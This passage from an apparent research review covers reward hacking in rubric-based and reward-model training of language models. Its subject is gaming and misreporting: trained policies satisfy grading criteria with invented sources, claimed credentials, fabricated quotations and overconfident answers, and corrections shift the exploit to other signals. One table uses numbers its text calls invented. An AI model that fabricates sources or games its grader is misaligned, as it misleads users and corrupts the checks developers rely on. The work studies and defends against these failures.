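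Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. They credited a criterion when the answer met only part of it (36.0% of cases), when the required content was missing or merely implied (34.6%), or when the answer was only loosely related to it (29.4%). For example, if a criterion asks for a storage time and a supporting source, a grader making these mistakes might accept an answer that gives no source, alludes to official guidance, or cites a general guide to food safety.

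The researchers also found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They had the policy write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This measure closely tracked the panel's scores within each run (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. By contrast, in the runs with the weaker grader, the training grader's score kept rising after the panel's scores had peaked.

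### When the rubric leaves something out

A stronger grader did not solve the other problem. After medical training with gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

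Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90.2% of the weight went to criteria for whether an answer contains something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the grader to check whether a statement is true or that penalise unwanted content. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones.

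A criterion that requires only that an answer cite a source has the same defect, because an invented source meets it. Even a grader that applied the criterion perfectly would reward the invented source.

With the stronger grader, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 on medical questions, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science questions. The evidence that the balance of criteria caused the decline is only correlational, since the researchers did not train on a reweighted rubric. They also ran each configuration only once, and their panel consisted of models that may miss the same flaws as the graders.

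*RubricArmor* tries to repair defects in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step, so that the rubric varies during training. This may not reduce the reward for an invented source. If a rubric has five equally weighted criteria and the grader wrongly credits one because of an invented source, that criterion adds 0.2 to the score. If training keeps three of the five at random and rescales the score, the criterion is kept 60% of the time and adds a third when it is, so it still adds 0.2 on average.

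Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to test such repairs. They give a judge a known bias, train a policy against that judge, and identify when the policy starts to exploit the bias. They compare biases by how easily a policy discovers them and how far it can exploit them, which roughly parallels propensity and false-positive rate. Researchers could use the same method with a judge that favours stated credentials to test whether a policy learns to invent a profession and which checks prevent it.

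## Why removing one signal can strengthen another

A developer who stops a grader from rewarding citations may get a policy that claims more credentials. Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for cases where a correction aimed at one feature of answers leads training to exploit another. In their training experiment, a penalty on length made the policy overconfident and less accurate. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with credentials or citations, so the risk for those signals is an inference.

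### Signals that compete and signals that occur together

The features of an answer usually vary together. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, notes that a preferred answer may be both longer and more confident than the rejected one. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter, so a penalty on length could favour flattery.

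The effect of a correction depends on how the signals combine in the starting policy. Suppose a grader adds 0.405 points for a citation and 0.405 for a credential. At a beta of 0.1, each bonus multiplies the relative probability of an answer by about 58. Two starting policies each cite a source in 5% of answers and claim a credential in 5%. Policy A never does both in the same answer. Policy B does both in 4% of answers, and uses each signal alone in 1%. The developer then removes the citation bonus, and the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives these shares:

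| Starting policy | Signal | With the citation bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, never both | Citations | 43% | 1.3% |
| A, never both | Credentials | 43% | 75% |
| B, usually both | Citations | 99% | 60% |
| B, usually both | Credentials | 99% | 75% |

When the grader stops rewarding citations, credentials become more common in policy A's answers because the two signals compete there. In policy B, credentials become less common, but most answers still cite a source because citations usually accompany the credentials that the grader still rewards.

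GRPO can strengthen the remaining signal in another way. It divides each answer's lead over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which may shrink when the citation bonus is removed. If the standard deviation falls from 0.5 points to 0.4, a 0.405-point lead from a credential grows from 0.81 standard deviations to 1.01, even though the grader rewards credentials no more than before.

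### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on general instructions. The grader was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading open reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer, and trained each version for 600 steps with four random seeds.

They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-form answers, and asked for the probability that each answer was right. They also measured multiple-choice accuracy on MMLU and how often a policy gave up a correct answer when a user objected.

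| Measure | Starting model | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
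| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the larger penalty, the changes in length, confidence, calibration and TriviaQA accuracy were all statistically significant. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy did not clearly change. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to the starting model's, so the penalty caused the damage, not ordinary training against this grader.

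The proposed cause is that hedges make answers longer. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" is about nine tokens longer than "The answer is", so the larger penalty deducts an extra 0.72 points for it. Reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower, and a length penalty lowers those scores further. Lamparth and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

It also leaves much of the result unexplained. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of this increase and higher confidence for only 0.04. Dropping hedges could raise stated confidence, but it would not by itself make more answers wrong. The researchers did not check whether the penalised policies refused or abstained more often, which would also lower accuracy. The 95% interval for accuracy under the larger penalty is 0.29 to 0.52, so the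 four runs probably differed a lot. The experiment is stronger evidence that the penalty did harm than that the policy replaced length with confidence.

Other policies may respond to the same penalty differently. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier PPO experiment in which three length-penalised models drifted into over-cautious refusals, but the experiment did not compare their refusals with those of unpenalised models.

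### What a fixed set of answers cannot show

Developers usually test a corrected grader by scoring a fixed set of answers. In the example with policies A and B, the corrected grader is the same in both cases, so it gives the same scores on any such set. Yet the correction makes credentials more common in one policy's answers and less common in the other's.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies and hold the grader, the correction and the test set fixed. Every measure computed from the test set is the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of each answer. But the correction succeeds cleanly with only one of the policies. With the others, it improves quality but shifts another bias, moves the bias elsewhere without improving quality, or lowers quality.

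Fixed tests still have some use despite the proof. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models and compared their benchmark accuracy with the quality of the policies they produced. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. A benchmark score therefore helps predict policy quality, but it can't prove that a correction worked.

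Comparing the resulting policies supplies the missing information. Write π for the policy trained against the original grader and π′ for the one trained against the corrected grader. For each feature *j* that the developer tracks, such as the share of answers with a credential, and for true quality *J*, calculate

$$\Delta_j = \text{average}_{\pi'}(j) - \text{average}_{\pi}(j), \qquad \Delta J = J(\pi') - J(\pi)$$

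These differences are enough to classify the result:

| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Improvement with a shifted bias |
| Stays the same | No measured effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The right-hand column counts a change in either direction, so it would also include the fall in policy B's credentials. A developer should therefore report the direction of each change as well as the label.

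The comparison is evidence only about the features that someone measured. A policy could replace citations with a commanding tone, and a test that counts only citations and credentials would miss the change. The choice of quality measure matters just as much. A developer who had checked only MMLU in the length experiment would have seen no harm.

### Published corrections under the same test

Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction on five reward models, using each to pick the best of 64 answers. The correction estimates how scores rise with length across a set of answers and subtracts that trend. On general instructions, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037.

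Best-of-N selection, however, compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average strength of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and from 0.076 to 0.096 on mathematics problems. For one reward model, the accuracy of the selected mathematics answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a direction from the reward model's activations, did better. On general instructions, it weakened the within-prompt correlation for all five reward models. A judge preferred the answers selected with this correction for four of the models and those selected without it for the fifth.

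Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 papers that propose or test ways to reduce such biases. Five of the methods lowered quality in at least one setting, two of them only in the re-tests just described. Twelve improved the resulting policy, but their authors did not track enough other features to rule out substitution. The published results for the other thirteen did not isolate or measure the effect on the policy's true quality. None of the 30 papers measured how much confidence the resulting policies expressed. The papers did not report the evidence needed to call the methods successful, but the survey does not show that the methods failed.

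### A test for defences against authority claims

The same comparison can test a defence such as removing citations before grading.

1. Choose at least two starting policies from different model families, since the outcome can depend on which signals each policy already combines.
2. Train each policy with and without the defence, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps, with several random seeds. Best-of-N selection is a cheaper but more limited substitute.
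3. Count credentials, expressions of certainty, citations and self-assessments in the full answers that users would see. Hedges, length, refusals and agreement with the user belong on the list too.
4. Measure correctness with a gold check that does not share the grader's weaknesses, such as reference answers or people who look up the facts.
5. If correctness falls, repeat the test with a weaker version of the defence. An improvement at lower strength would suggest that the original correction was too strong.

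The numbers below are invented to show how to read the results. Each column describes 1,000 test answers.

| Invented example | Policy A, no defence | Policy A, defence | Policy B, no defence | Policy B, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 48% | 9% | 52% | 11% |
| Claims a credential | 6% | 31% | 5% | 6% |
| Expresses certainty | 40% | 42% | 38% | 37% |
| Vouches for itself | 12% | 13% | 10% | 11% |
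| Correct | 71% | 66% | 70% | 75% |

The defence removes most citations from both policies, so a developer who counted only citations would call it a success. But Policy A replaced citations with credentials and became less accurate, which is harmful substitution. Policy B improved without a clear change in the other signals.

With 1,000 answers per column, sampling error alone could shift the difference in correctness by about four points, so the five-point changes are barely distinguishable from chance. Differences between training runs add more uncertainty, as the wide interval in the length experiment shows.

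For policy A, the developer could also deduct points for false credentials. That would be another correction, so the whole test would need repeating.

### Searching for biases nobody listed

A list of features to track can only include what someone thought of. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) have a language model propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. They applied the method to the reward model used as the grader in the length experiment. Lamparth and colleagues report that 10 of 17 candidate features raised the scores it gave, even though a strong LLM judge disfavored them. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. The quotation is claimed sourcing, an authority signal that the length experiment did not count.

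*UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data instead of a grader. In one human-preference benchmark, it found patterns in length, formatting and refusal language without instructions to look for them.

A proposed bias still needs testing. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a model to describe why a reward model scored one answer above another. They check each description by adding the behaviour it names to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. After they trained the model on the results of such checks, 38% to 48% of its descriptions passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's.

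Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, work backwards from a trained policy to the rewards that could have produced it. Rearranging the formula for the KL-penalised optimum gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

so at a beta of 0.1, an answer that training made ten times as likely, relative to another answer, must have had a lead of about 0.23 points over it. To estimate these scores, the researchers mix one answer from the trained policy with several from the starting policy and train a network to pick out the first. They then split the network's score into contributions from separate internal features, and flag those that contribute unusually much to known examples of reward hacking.

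In a policy with a length bias, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups that nobody had specified in advance: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacked answers, so someone must already know what the failure looks like.

Penalising the flagged features reduced the gap between the training score and the true score from 1.86 to 0.41 in one test, while an ordinary length penalty reduced it only to 1.32. In another test, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and the policy still refused harmful ones about as often as before. The main results do not cover stated confidence, credentials or citations. Since caveats were among the flagged features, penalising them might encourage overconfidence, as the length penalty seems to have done.

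Changing the grader can also replace one fault with another. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against two equally accurate reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. They then asked the policies about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, and separately asked them ordinary factual questions.

| Policy and grader | Invented details | Left factual questions unanswered |
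|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen, Qwen-based grader | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen, Llama-based grader | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, before training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama, Qwen-based grader | 100% | 10% |
| Llama, Llama-based grader | 30% | 98% |

Switching to the Llama-based grader would largely stop the inventions, but the policy would then answer many factual questions by explaining how to look them up.

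Wang and colleagues also tried a defence that needs no list of biases. For a random sample of answers, they replaced the grader's score with a more trusted one and deducted points if the grader had overrated the answer. Separate LLM judges then compared the trained Qwen policy with its starting version. The trained version won 66.6% of comparisons with no defence, 60.4% with a length penalty and 71.4% when the researchers checked a fifth of the answers in this way.

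These checks are only as reliable as the trusted score, which is the average of two reward models' scores. One of those models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, gave extra points for a fabricated quotation.
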